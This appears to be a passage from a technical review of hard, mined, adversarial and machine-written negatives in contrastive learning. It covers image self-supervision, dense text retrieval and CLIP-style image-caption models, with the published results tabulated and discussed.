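Implicit feature modification starts from the embeddings of real images. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *AdCo*, replaced the negatives altogether with 65,536 vectors that don't represent any particular image. The network adjusts its parameters to lower the InfoNCE loss, and the vectors move to raise it. At each step, a negative n moves in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(n\,|\,q_i)\,q_i,$$

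where the $q_i$ are the embeddings of the N queries in the current batch and $p(n|q_i)$ is the probability that the network mistakes n for the positive. Each negative therefore moves towards the queries that it is already most likely to be confused with. All the negatives can keep up with the network as it changes, whereas MoCo v2 replaces only the oldest part of its queue at each step.

The vectors helped most early in training. After 10 epochs, AdCo's accuracy was 44.4%, about 5 points above MoCo v2's. After 200 epochs, it was 68.6% against 67.5%, and after 800 epochs, 72.8% against 71.1%. The benefit on other data was uneven. On VOC, another collection of photographs, a classifier using AdCo's features scored 93.1 for recognising objects, compared with 87.1 for MoCo v2. On COCO, AdCo scored 41.8 for locating objects, compared with 42.0 for MoCo v2.

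Robinson and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet100, using general training settings they had tuned for MoCo v2, and found AdCo slightly behind, at 78.9% against 80.4%. With each method's default ImageNet settings, AdCo was ahead, at 72.4% against 71.8%. A difference of about a point between the methods is therefore smaller than the effect of tuning.

Qi and Shah's 2022 survey, *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, distinguishes adversaries that alter the pixels of an image from those that act on its features. Pixel-level methods often aim to make a network robust to deliberate attacks, while feature-level methods such as AdCo usually aim at better accuracy on ordinary images. When Robinson and colleagues compared their own method, implicit feature modification, with a leading pixel-level method, theirs did better on ordinary images and the pixel-level method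 did better on images that an attacker had altered. So training against an adversary made the network more robust mainly to the kind of change that the adversary could make.

In *ViTAMINS*, Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making artificial negatives. They added the negatives to a standard contrastive method and trained vision transformers, a newer type of network than those in the earlier experiments. Each way of making them started from the hardest embeddings in a queue. The table shows the smaller transformer's accuracy after 100 epochs.

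| Artificial negatives added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.2% |
| Adversarial: hard negatives shifted to be more similar to the query | 69.3% |
| Blends of two hard negatives | 69.6% |
| All six kinds tested | 70.0% |

The adversarial negatives added only 0.1 points, less than simple blends of existing negatives did. Using all six kinds together helped more, but it also meant six times as many artificial negatives.

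The timing of the artificial negatives also mattered. In 300-epoch runs, accuracy was 73.1% when Giakoumoglou and colleagues switched them off for the last 100 epochs and 72.2% when they left them on. Without any artificial negatives, the standard method reached 72.3% in their own run and 72.8% in its original publication. Leaving the artificial negatives on until the end therefore removed the whole benefit, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The artificial negatives also did harm at the very start, before the features had any useful structure.

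### Learning without negatives

A network trained only on positives could give every image the same embedding. The two copies of each image would then match perfectly, but the features would be useless. Researchers call this collapse, and the original purpose of negatives was to prevent it.

BYOL, a method from 2020, avoids collapse without negative examples. One network receives one copy of an image, and a small extra network, the predictor, uses its output to predict the embedding of the other copy. That second embedding comes from a slowly changing average of the first network's earlier versions. Training adjusts the first network and the predictor to improve the prediction, but not the averaged network directly. A simpler method, SimSiam, works without the averaging.

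Hu and colleagues compared these methods with AdCo after 200 epochs on the same type of network. When each copy of an image took a turn as the query, AdCo and BYOL both reached 70.6% accuracy, and SimSiam reached 70.0%. With 8,192 negatives, which had about as many parameters as BYOL's predictor, AdCo reached 70.2%. BYOL needed somewhat more computing time per epoch. Adversarial negatives were therefore an efficient way to train the network, but they gave no advantage in accuracy over BYOL, which uses no negatives.

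The most successful methods of this kind belong to the DINO line, developed mainly at Meta. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a moving average of the student's, on different crops of the same image. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) describes the second version, DINOv2, as the first method without labels or captions to produce general-purpose features competitive with those of CLIP, which learns from captioned images.

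*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the latest version, a network with 6.7 billion parameters. It was trained on about 1.7 billion images chosen from 17 billion public Instagram images, plus some standard research datasets. Its features matched those of CLIP's successors at classifying whole images and were clearly better for tasks that need detail, such as outlining objects. Other programs could use the features for these tasks without retraining the network.

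These results show that a network can learn to tell objects apart without anyone supplying negatives, but not that contrast between images is unnecessary. DINOv3's training objective includes a term that spreads the features of different images apart within groups of 16. Another step balances how images are assigned across a large set of learned categories, so that they can't all end up in the same one. The network therefore still has to treat different images differently, although no single image acts as a hard negative.

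Human choices also replace some of the information that negatives would provide. When a designer treats a cropped and recoloured copy of an image as a second positive, the network learns to ignore position and exact colour. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* calls this dependence on hand-made alterations an important limitation. The choice of images also matters. In shorter test runs, Siméoni and colleagues found that their selected images gave an ImageNet accuracy of 87.2%, compared with 84.8% for unselected ones. On a test of finding photographs of the same Paris landmark, the score rose from 63.3 to 85.9. Part of the selection process was to find images similar to those in existing research datasets.

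Removing negatives also doesn't prevent one feature from improving at another's expense. During long training runs, DINOv3's accuracy at classifying whole images kept rising, but its ability to outline objects began to fall after about 200,000 steps. In the largest network, that ability fell below its early level. A researcher tracking only classification accuracy would have missed this decline. Siméoni and colleagues fixed it by training the network to preserve an earlier version's pattern of similarities between different parts of an image.

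DINOv3's features don't label anything as good or bad, so Bricman's evaluator would still need a classifier trained on them with examples of each class, including negatives. The tests also used ordinary photographs rather than images that an agent had optimised to get a high score.

As of 2026, contrastive learning from images alone is no longer the main approach. Giakoumoglou and colleagues note that it has received less attention lately, and they present their results as a reason to reconsider it. Their best small transformer beat their own run of the original DINO, 73.1% to 72.3%, when both trained for 300 epochs without extra crops. It also scored higher on a test of tracking objects through video, 44.3 to 39.1, but the original DINO scores 61.8 on that test with its full training recipe.

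Negatives remain important where images come with text, and some current systems combine both kinds of training. In *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to reproduce the features of three others: DINOv3, SigLIP2 (trained with captions) and SAM3 (a model for outlining objects).

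## Search systems trained on mined and on machine-written negatives

Hard-negative mining comes from face detection in the 1990s. Almost any patch of a picture without a face can serve as a negative, so a training set can't include them all. In *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) trace the solution to Sung and Poggio, who trained a detector on faces and a small random set of background patches, ran it on more pictures and added its false alarms to the negatives. In *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, Rowley, Baluja and Kanade did the same, which spared them from choosing non-face examples by hand.

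Training on only the hardest negatives can fail. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to give photographs of the same person similar embeddings. When they always chose the hardest negatives, the network could collapse early in training and give every photograph the same embedding. They used "semi-hard" negatives instead, which are slightly farther from the query photograph than the positive is. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) points out that FaceNet's collapse occurred with batches of thousands of images. Other researchers, using batches of 72, got their best results from the hardest negatives. The hardest negative in a batch of 72 is usually easier than the hardest in a batch of several thousand, which may explain the difference.

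### How dense retrieval uses negatives

Older search programs such as BM25 rank documents by the words they share with the query, so they can miss an answer that uses different words. Dense retrieval uses one network to turn the query into an embedding and another to do the same for every passage in the collection. The program computes the passage embeddings in advance, then answers a query by finding the passages whose embeddings have the largest dot product with the query's. Training typically uses the InfoNCE loss, with a passage that answers the query as the positive.

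Nobody has judged most of the passages used as negatives. According to *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020), MS MARCO, a widely used collection of questions from the search engine Bing, has 8.8 million passages but an average of only 1.1 labelled positives per question. Annotators marked the relevant passages among a few that an existing search program had found. Training treats all other passages as negatives, which is nearly always right for a random passage but often wrong for one that a good search program ranks near the top.

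The simplest way to mine negatives is to run BM25 once before training. *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that this favours passages that share exact words with the query. ANCE instead takes negatives from the top results of the retriever being trained and refreshes them during training, so they change as the learner does, much as an adversary's would.

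Mislabelling also gets worse as the retriever improves. Suppose five passages answer a question but only one is labelled. An early retriever might place two of the other four among its top 20 unlabelled results, so 10% of the negatives mined from those results would be mislabelled. A perfect retriever would rank all four at the top, so 20% would be mislabelled, including the four hardest negatives.

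### How often mined negatives are mislabelled

Qu and colleagues checked the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions by hand. About 70% were relevant or highly relevant. For a question about how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, the second-ranked "negative" included the fact that 0.005 megahertz is 5 kilohertz.

They filtered the mined negatives with a cross-encoder, a network that reads the question and passage together, and kept only the passages it scored below 0.1. A cross-encoder is more accurate than comparing two embeddings but too slow to run on millions of passages for every query. The table shows MRR@10 on MS MARCO. Each question scores 100 divided by the rank of its first relevant passage, or 0 if no relevant passage ranks in the top ten, and MRR@10 is the average over all questions.

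| Negatives | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| Passages belonging to other questions | 33.3 |
| With mined negatives added, unfiltered | 26.0 |
| With mined negatives added, filtered | 36.4 |

Without the filter, mined negatives hurt performance overall. The cross-encoder was trained on the same incomplete labels, but its negatives were sampled at random from the top 1,000 results, where mislabelled passages are probably rarer than at the very top.

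Mined negatives can help even without a filter. *Condenser* (2021), which introduced a way to prepare language models for retrieval, reported clear gains from them. A standard language model also improved when trained on negatives that the Condenser retriever had mined. The paper suggests that these negatives may have been of higher quality, but this is a conjecture.

*Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to look for mislabelled negatives on a much larger scale. GPT-4o mini examined the mined negatives for each question, and the more expensive GPT-4o rechecked the questions that GPT-4o mini flagged. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how many questions had at least one mislabelled negative.

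| Collection | Questions with a mislabelled negative |
|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 67% |
| FiQA-2018 (finance) | 33% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 33% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 12% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 6% |
| SciDocsRR (scientific papers) | 3% |

The paper's text gives a maximum of 56% for MS MARCO, but its counts, 326,301 of 485,823 questions, work out to about 67%. These percentages are shares of questions, so they aren't comparable with Qu and colleagues' 70%, which is a share of top-ranked passages. MS MARCO questions had 25 mined negatives on average, and most of the affected questions across the collections had only one or two that were mislabelled.

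GPT-4o made mistakes too. One question asked whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* was a food magazine, and GPT-4o accepted a passage about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*. On 670 pairs of questions and negatives, its agreement with human judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.39 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the rates are rough estimates.

Thakur and colleagues then trained retrievers on the original data and on two corrected versions. They measured NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results and has a maximum of 100. The "unseen" columns cover seven collections not in the training data.

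| Mislabelled negatives | Small retriever, 16 collections | Small, 7 unseen | Large retriever, 16 collections | Large, 7 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 50.8 | 42.5 | 50.4 | 44.1 |
| Removed | 51.1 | 43.1 | 50.2 | 43.3 |
| Relabelled as positives | 51.5 | 44.5 | 51.8 | 45.4 |

Removing the mislabelled negatives helped the small retriever slightly but did not help the large one. Relabelling them as positives helped both, especially on unseen collections. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the additional positives, which gave the retriever a wider range of good answers to learn from.

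In *ARHN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat uncertain cases separately. A language model extracts the part of each passage that best answers the question, if any part does, and then ranks these extracts. A mined negative becomes a positive if its extract ranks above that of the labelled positive. If it ranks lower, the method drops the passage from training. Only passages with no relevant extract remain negatives. Relabelling and dropping together worked better than either alone.

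An option that takes less work is to avoid drawing negatives from the top of the ranking. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes SimANS, which samples negatives ranked close to the positive. Like FaceNet's semi-hard negatives, these are difficult but less likely to be mislabelled.

### A generator that learns which negatives to choose

Bose, Ling and Cao (2018), in *Adversarial Contrastive Estimation*, trained a second network to choose negatives that the first would misclassify. They worked with words and simple facts rather than documents. For a fact such as "a poodle is a kind of dog", the usual method makes a negative by replacing one part at random, which might give "a poodle is a kind of teaspoon". The second network instead learns a probability for every possible replacement, given the rest of the fact, and might come to give "cat" a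 higher probability than "teaspoon".

The negatives come from a mixture of the two sources:

$$\lambda\,p_{random}(y) + (1-\lambda)\,g(y\,|\,x).$$

Here x is the part of the fact that stays the same, y is the replacement, g is the generator and λ is the share of random negatives. The two networks compete as in a GAN, but choosing a word is a discrete step, so the learner's gradient can't pass back to the generator. The generator instead learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to choose replacements that gave the learner a high loss.

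Trial and error works only if the generator keeps trying different replacements. If it settles on a few favourites and the learner masters them, the generator has little chance of finding anything harder. The random negatives keep training going when this happens. Bose and colleagues also added a penalty to make it less likely:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \log k - H(g)\bigr).$$

H(g) is the generator's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its choices. Log k is the entropy of an even spread over k options. With k = 10, the target is 2.30. A generator that chose between the same two words with equal probability would have an entropy of 0.69, so its penalty would be 1.61.

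The generator can also choose true statements as negatives. "A poodle is a kind of animal" looks like an excellent negative because the learner gives it a high score. A random sampler would rarely choose it, but an adversary can learn to choose such statements repeatedly and cancel what the learner gained from the positives. Bose and colleagues checked each negative against the list of known facts. If it was on the list, they excluded it from the learner's training and gave the generator a large penalty, because otherwise the generator could have kept producing true statements that had no effect on the learner. The check can't catch a true statement that is missing from the list, and in MS MARCO most of the relevant passages may be missing.

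The adversary sped up learning considerably. After one pass through Wikipedia, Bose and colleagues compared their word embeddings with human ratings of how similar pairs of words are. On a test of rare words, the correlation (multiplied by 100) was 18.9 with random negatives, 30.0 with adversarial ones and 32.7 with a mixture of the two. On another test, the figures were 31.4, 58.1 and 55.0, so adding random negatives didn't always help.

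On WN18, a collection of facts, the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer rose from 0.527 to 0.792. The right answer still ranked in the top ten about 95% of the time, so the gain came from ordering the leading candidates better. Versions with the entropy penalty did much better than versions without it. However, ComplEx, a different model published two years earlier, had scored 0.941, so the choice of model could matter more than the adversary.

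Bose and colleagues' generator chose from the same words and entities that appeared in the positives, so a learner could not identify a negative by its writing style. A generator that writes whole documents may give its negatives a recognizable style.

### Negatives written by a language model

A language model can write a near miss that no existing document contains. Zhang and colleagues, in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, tested whether such documents improve retrieval. They trained a small retriever on about 10,000 questions from each of four collections, one of them a Chinese translation of MS MARCO. For each question, they mined 15 negatives with BM25 and had a language model write hard negatives based on the question and its positive document. The plain mixture added three of the written negatives to the 15 mined ones. The table shows NDCG@10.

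| Negatives | MS MARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 |
| Mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Machine-written only | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Plain mixture | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| Repaired mixture | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

The retriever learned almost nothing useful from machine-written negatives alone. If it had only learned to reject machine-written text, that skill would not have helped on the test collections, which consist of real documents. Adding three machine-written documents to 15 mined ones lowered the score below that of random negatives on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. But mixing the two without repairs helped slightly on the Chinese collection, so machine-written negatives are not always harmful.

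Mined negatives gave lower recall than random negatives on three of the four collections, meaning that fewer of the relevant documents reached the top ten. The repaired mixture had the best recall on every collection except HotpotQA, where random negatives did better.

### Off-target text and source cues

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to two problems. First, the language model often wrote documents that missed the point of the question. They used a separate network to embed the questions and documents for 2,000 queries from the Chinese collection, and grouped similar embeddings into clusters. About 24% of the machine-written negatives fell into clusters that contained nothing else, while no other kind of text formed its own clusters.

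A language model labelled 89% of the isolated documents as generic, encyclopaedia-like text, compared with 64% of the other machine-written negatives. The less isolated ones more often changed a specific detail, such as the person or date. When Zhang and colleagues generated the negatives three times, different questions produced isolated documents each time, so the problem wasn't mainly caused by a fixed set of awkward questions.

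The second problem was that even documents with suitable content had traces of machine writing that could distinguish them from mined negatives. At the start of training, the average machine-written negative had 1.34 times as much weight in the loss as the average mined one. By the last checkpoint, it had less than 0.5% as much. The retriever had learned to reject the machine-written documents easily, while the mined ones remained difficult.

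If the machine-written negatives had merely become too easy, the retriever should have done about as well as with mined negatives alone. Zhang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradients, the directions in which different examples push the network's parameters. Early in training, the gradient from machine-written negatives mostly opposed the one from positives, with a cosine of −0.73. Later the cosine was −0.24, so the two were closer to perpendicular. Meanwhile, the gradient from machine-written negatives grew from 0.91 to 1.42 times the size of the gradient from mined ones. They concluded that training had drifted from learning which documents answer the question to learning who wrote them.

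The gradients alone don't establish this, because the opposition should also weaken if the retriever learns to separate positives from negatives by their content. The gradient's growth is also puzzling, because InfoNCE scales each negative's gradient by its weight, and that weight had fallen almost to zero. In a later comparison by the same researchers, the gradient from machine-written negatives was 0.58 times as large as the gradient from mined negatives. The harm may also have occurred early, while the machine-written documents still had a lot of weight.

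### Repairing the text and the training

The first repair changes how the language model writes. It begins by listing the requirements that a document must meet to answer the question, and then writes a document that breaks one of them while keeping to the topic. If the question asks which enzyme causes a reaction, for example, the document might:

- name a related enzyme instead;
- describe the right enzyme's structure rather than its function;
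- break a condition in the question, such as by describing events from 2017 when it asks about 2019.

The language model also receives mined negatives to rewrite or imitate, so that its documents have the style and imperfections of the real collection. With this method, the share of machine-written negatives in isolated clusters fell from 24% to 3%. Their average similarity to the question fell from 0.631 to 0.516, close to the 0.529 of mined negatives.

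When the retriever trained only on the improved documents, NDCG@10 rose from 0 to 34.58 on the Chinese collection but stayed below 0.1 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so better-written documents were not enough by themselves.

The second repair adds a term to the training loss that makes it harder to tell the source of a negative from its similarity score. For each question, the program converts the similarities of all the negatives into probabilities that add up to 1. It then computes

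$$L_{extra} = -H_{written} + \left(P_{written} - \frac{N_{written}}{N_{written}+N_{mined}}\right)^2.$$

$P_{written}$ is the total probability of the machine-written negatives, and the N's are the numbers of negatives of each kind. With three machine-written and 15 mined negatives, the target for $P_{written}$ is 3/18, or one sixth. If the retriever gives all three machine-written documents very low similarities, $P_{written}$ falls towards zero and the penalty grows. $H_{written}$ is the entropy of the probabilities within the machine-written group.

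Entropy is highest when all three of these negatives have the same probability, and therefore the same similarity, although Zhang and colleagues describe the entropy term as spreading them across the range of similarity scores. The second term, which keeps the group's share proportional to its size, probably hides which negatives are machine-written. The extra loss adjusts only the embeddings of the machine-written documents.

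Tests on TriviaQA separate the effects of the two repairs. Every retriever in the table also trained on the 15 mined negatives.

| Machine-written negatives added | Ordinary loss | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.75 | not applicable |
| Plain | 53.16 | 57.11 |
| Breaking one requirement | 57.61 | 59.02 |

The second row is the best evidence that the retriever's use of source cues caused much of the harm. The extra loss raised the score by almost four points without any improvement in the writing. The evidence is still indirect, because Zhang and colleagues did not test documents with the same content but different styles.

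After the repair, adding more machine-written negatives continued to help, though not at every step. With ten per question, the TriviaQA score reached 60.65, almost four points above mined negatives alone. Adding three each to only a tenth of the questions raised the score by 0.88 points. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the settings for the extra loss by comparing scores on TriviaQA, which may inflate the results there. They also tested only one small retriever, and other language models may leave different traces in the negatives they write.

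The language model wrote its negatives before training began and received no feedback from the retriever, so they were not adversarial. Feedback could help with source cues, because it would push the adversary to change its style whenever the retriever used that style to identify its documents. But feedback would also favour documents that actually answer the question, as it favoured true statements in Bose and colleagues' experiments. Their check against known facts would not detect a correct answer that the adversary had just written.

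## Image-caption models trained on altered captions

A simple rule can turn a true image caption into a hard negative by swapping two words. Researchers have trained many models on such captions, and have tested whether the gains extend to negatives made differently and whether the models still accept hard positives.

### How CLIP can ignore word order

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns images into embeddings and another that does the same for captions. Each training batch contains N images from the web with their captions. The InfoNCE loss applies in both directions, so the model has to match each image to its own caption and each caption to its own image. The negatives are the captions and images of the other pairs in the batch.

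Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, argue that these negatives are too easy to teach a model grammar. A batch will rarely contain both "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so a model can find the right caption by detecting a horse and some grass. A bag-of-words model treats a caption as an unordered collection of words.

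A test called ARO has more than 50,000 cases. When CLIP had to choose between a caption that stated a relation correctly and one that reversed it, it was right 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 62% when the wrong caption swapped two attributes, as in "the open cat and the crouched door" for a picture of a crouched cat and an open door.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also shuffled the words of every caption in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the images before the shuffling and 34.1% after it. They call such losses marginal, which understates the loss for CLIP, but the model clearly didn't need word order to find many of the captions.

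CLIP's embeddings may contain more information than these scores suggest. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the problem to how image and text embeddings are compared, rather than to either embedding alone.

### NegCLIP

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' remedy, NegCLIP, is a version of CLIP trained further on COCO. For each caption, a program makes a negative by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" might become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". The program also adds similar-looking photographs to each batch.

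Write $s(i,c)$ for the similarity between image i and caption c, $c_j^-$ for the altered version of caption $c_j$, and τ for the temperature. The loss for image i is then

$$L_i = -\log\frac{e^{s(i,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}\left(e^{s(i,c_j)/\tau}+e^{s(i,c_j^-)/\tau}\right)}.$$

In ordinary CLIP training, every caption is the correct match for one image, so wording alone can't identify a wrong caption. NegCLIP also trains on altered captions, which are never the correct match for any image, so it can lower its loss by learning to recognize their wording.

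NegCLIP's negatives are not adversarial, because a fixed program makes the swaps and gets no feedback from the model. The other altered captions in this section also come from rules or language models that don't adapt to the learner.

The apparent gains were large. The table includes a control, which had further training on COCO without the hard negatives.

| Test | CLIP | Control | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
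| Relations | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO (guessing gives 20%) | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k (guessing gives 20%) | 59% | 50% | 91% |

The control did worse than CLIP on word order, so the hard negatives must account for NegCLIP's gains there.

### Models that never see the image

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that many altered captions were easy to spot without looking at the image. Some were implausible, such as "The grass is eating the horse", and others were ungrammatical. The researchers used two existing text-only models, one that rates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar. For each image, each of these "blind" models chose the caption it scored highest. The table compares them with the best of 17 CLIP models on tests from three collections.

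| Test | Better blind model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| ARO, relations | 61.7% | 53.9% |
| ARO, word order in COCO | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8% | 32.7% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7% | 77.0% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5% | 87.9% |

A blind model, which sees the captions but not the images, won on nine of the ten tests. It scored 82.6% on attributes, well above the 71% that NegCLIP had reached with access to the images.

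Hsieh and colleagues then built a new test, SugarCrepe, in three steps. ChatGPT altered the captions, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical. People removed altered captions that were still true, as can happen when "child" is changed to "girl". Finally, a program balanced the remaining pairs. If the true caption was more plausible by a certain amount in 300 pairs, and the altered caption was more plausible by the same amount in 100, the program would keep 100 of each. It did this for plausibility and grammar together, and both blind models fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

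Training on hard negatives helped much less on the new test than on the older ones. Hsieh and colleagues recreated the older kinds of test using COCO captions to make the comparison fair. The table shows models trained on the same kind of caption change that each test used.

| Change | Older test, control | Older test, hard negatives | SugarCrepe, control | SugarCrepe, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
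| Replaced word | 77.1% | 94.5% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Swapped words | 68.8% | 94.5% | 70.8% | 76.2% |

Between the older tests and SugarCrepe, the gain from hard negatives fell from 17.4 points to 3.5 for replacements and from 25.7 to 5.4 for swaps. The controls had less room to improve on SugarCrepe, but this doesn't explain the difference, because hard negatives closed about 95% of the gap between control and human scores on the older replacement test and only 25% on SugarCrepe.

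Negation was the clearest case of a source cue. Another model, trained on negatives containing "no" or "not", scored 99.5% on the older negation test, compared with 61.2% for the control. A reader could get the same result by rejecting every caption that contained one of those words. SugarCrepe therefore leaves out negation and uses captions with a false addition instead. On these, the same model scored 85.8% and the control 85.6%. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that some models collapse after training on artificial negated captions and match text to unrelated images.

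The smaller gains on SugarCrepe may be real, but Hsieh and colleagues balanced the test against only two text cues and warn that others could remain. Machine-written documents had a similar weakness when used as negatives to train a search retriever, which seemed to learn to recognize who had written them.

### True captions that look altered

SugarCrepe still pairs every true caption with a false one, so a model that scores every altered caption lower can do well on it. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) added hard positives, which are altered captions that are still true. The table shows similarity scores for one of their examples, a picture of brown grass, from CLIP, a model trained on hard negatives, and their own model, trained on both hard negatives and hard positives.

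| Caption | CLIP | Hard negatives | Hard negatives and hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" (hard positive) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

For a picture of brown grass, CLIP wrongly scores "blue grass" above "brown grass". After training on hard negatives, the model scores "brown grass" higher by 0.009. But it scores "chestnut grass", also a true caption, below "blue grass", so it has not learned which colour words fit the picture. Only the last model scores both true captions above the false one.

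Kamath and colleagues tested this on 56,191 cases. For replacements, they hand-wrote substitutes that preserved the meaning, such as "near" for "next to". For swaps, they reversed two phrases but kept each attribute with its object, so "the crouched cat and the open door" became "the open door and the crouched cat".

The usual test requires the original caption to outscore the false one. The stricter test requires both the original and the hard positive to outscore the false caption. The drop in accuracy from the usual test to the stricter one is the percentage of cases in which the model scores the original above the false caption but the hard positive below it.

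| Model | Replacements: usual test | Stricter test | Loss | Swaps: usual test | Stricter test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 14.9 | 60.5% | 49.6% | 10.9 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 16.6 | 70.9% | 56.7% | 14.2 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 38.7 | 72.0% | 61.1% | 10.9 |
| Their model, hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 18.2 | 74.3% | 60.5% | 13.8 |
| Their model, both | 69.0% | 58.0% | 11.0 | 73.2% | 61.1% | 12.1 |
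| People | 97% | 97% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |

The paper's abstract reports a loss of 12.9 points for CLIP, which is the average for replacements and swaps. The introduction reports 14.9 points, which is the loss for replacements alone. The abstract's 99% figure for people is also an average, based on 100 examples of each kind.

Even random guessing loses 16.7 points on the stricter test, which makes CLIP's loss less striking. DAC-LLM, which was trained on captions written by a language model and on hard negatives with replaced words, lost far more, at 38.7 points. It beat CLIP by 26 points on the usual replacement test but by only two on the stricter one. NegCLIP still beat CLIP by five to seven points on the stricter tests, so hard negatives did bring some improvement that remained when the tests included hard positives.

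### Why the models became oversensitive

Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every altered caption was wrong. A model could therefore fit the data by accepting any unaltered caption that roughly matched the image.

DAC-LLM's average scores for replacements are consistent with this. It gave original captions 0.160, false ones 0.134 and hard positives 0.131, so both kinds of altered caption scored lower than the originals by about the same amount. CLIP's corresponding averages were 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229. The drop from 0.234 to 0.160 for original captions could cause problems, because developers use these scores to filter training data and judge generated images.

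Kamath and colleagues also say that oversensitivity spreads from one kind of change to another, but their evidence is weak. The five existing models trained on replacements lost an average of 11.9 points on swaps, compared with 10.9 for CLIP. The two trained on swaps lost about as much on replacements as CLIP did.

An adaptive adversary could make this worse by supplying mislabelled negatives, as it could in search. An adversary that selected the altered caption with the highest CLIP score would choose "chestnut grass" over "blue grass".

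### Training on hard negatives and hard positives together

To correct the oversensitivity, Kamath and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 to write a hard positive for each of 591,753 COCO captions. They then trained CLIP on the original captions, the hard positives, and an equal number of hard negatives.

Adding the hard positives reduced the loss on replacements from 18.2 points to 11.0, partly because the score on the usual test fell. Accuracy on the stricter test rose only from 55.7% to 58.0% for replacements and from 60.5% to 61.1% for swaps, and stayed far below the human scores. Most of the improvement over CLIP on the stricter test came from the hard negatives.

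The improvement was also limited to the kind of change in the training data. A model trained on swapped hard negatives and hard positives scored 51.6% on the stricter replacement test. An existing model trained only on swapped negatives scored 50.4%, so adding hard positives brought little benefit there. A model trained on replacement negatives and positives scored 55.6% on swaps, below the 57.7% scored by an existing model trained only on replacement negatives.

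Ordinary paraphrases were not a good substitute. Adding them to another method's hard negatives barely changed accuracy on the stricter test for replacements, from 44.5% to 45.0%, and lowered it from 61.6% to 45.4% for swaps. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases differed too much from the originals for the model to learn which small changes are harmless.

### Whether hard negatives are necessary

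In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the reason models ignore grammar. A long caption mentions so many things that a model can identify its image from the words alone, without their order. A short phrase such as "a red couch" is harder to match this way, because many pictures contain a couch and something else that is red. They therefore extracted the noun phrases from each caption and trained the model to match these, as well as the full caption, to the image. They also made the model use each phrase to select the relevant parts of the image.

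This method still uses negatives, which are phrases from other images. Each phrase is a positive for its own image, so the model can't reject it for its wording alone. The table shows results on SugarCrepe and on SugarCrepe++, a later test in which two true captions must both outscore the false one. The ImageNet column shows how often a model correctly matched a photograph to the name of its class. Pham and colleagues started from SigLIP, a stronger relative of CLIP. As a control, they also trained SigLIP on the same data in the ordinary way.

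| Model | SugarCrepe, replacements | SugarCrepe++, replacements | SugarCrepe++, swaps | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0% | 69.5% | 45.7% | 63.3% |
| NegCLIP | 85.0% | 69.1% | 53.4% | 55.7% |
| DAC-LLM | 89.5% | 53.7% | 32.2% | 51.1% |
| SigLIP, control | 85.6% | 73.5% | 49.8% | 75.9% |
| SigLIP, noun phrases | 88.3% | 79.7% | 55.2% | 73.5% |

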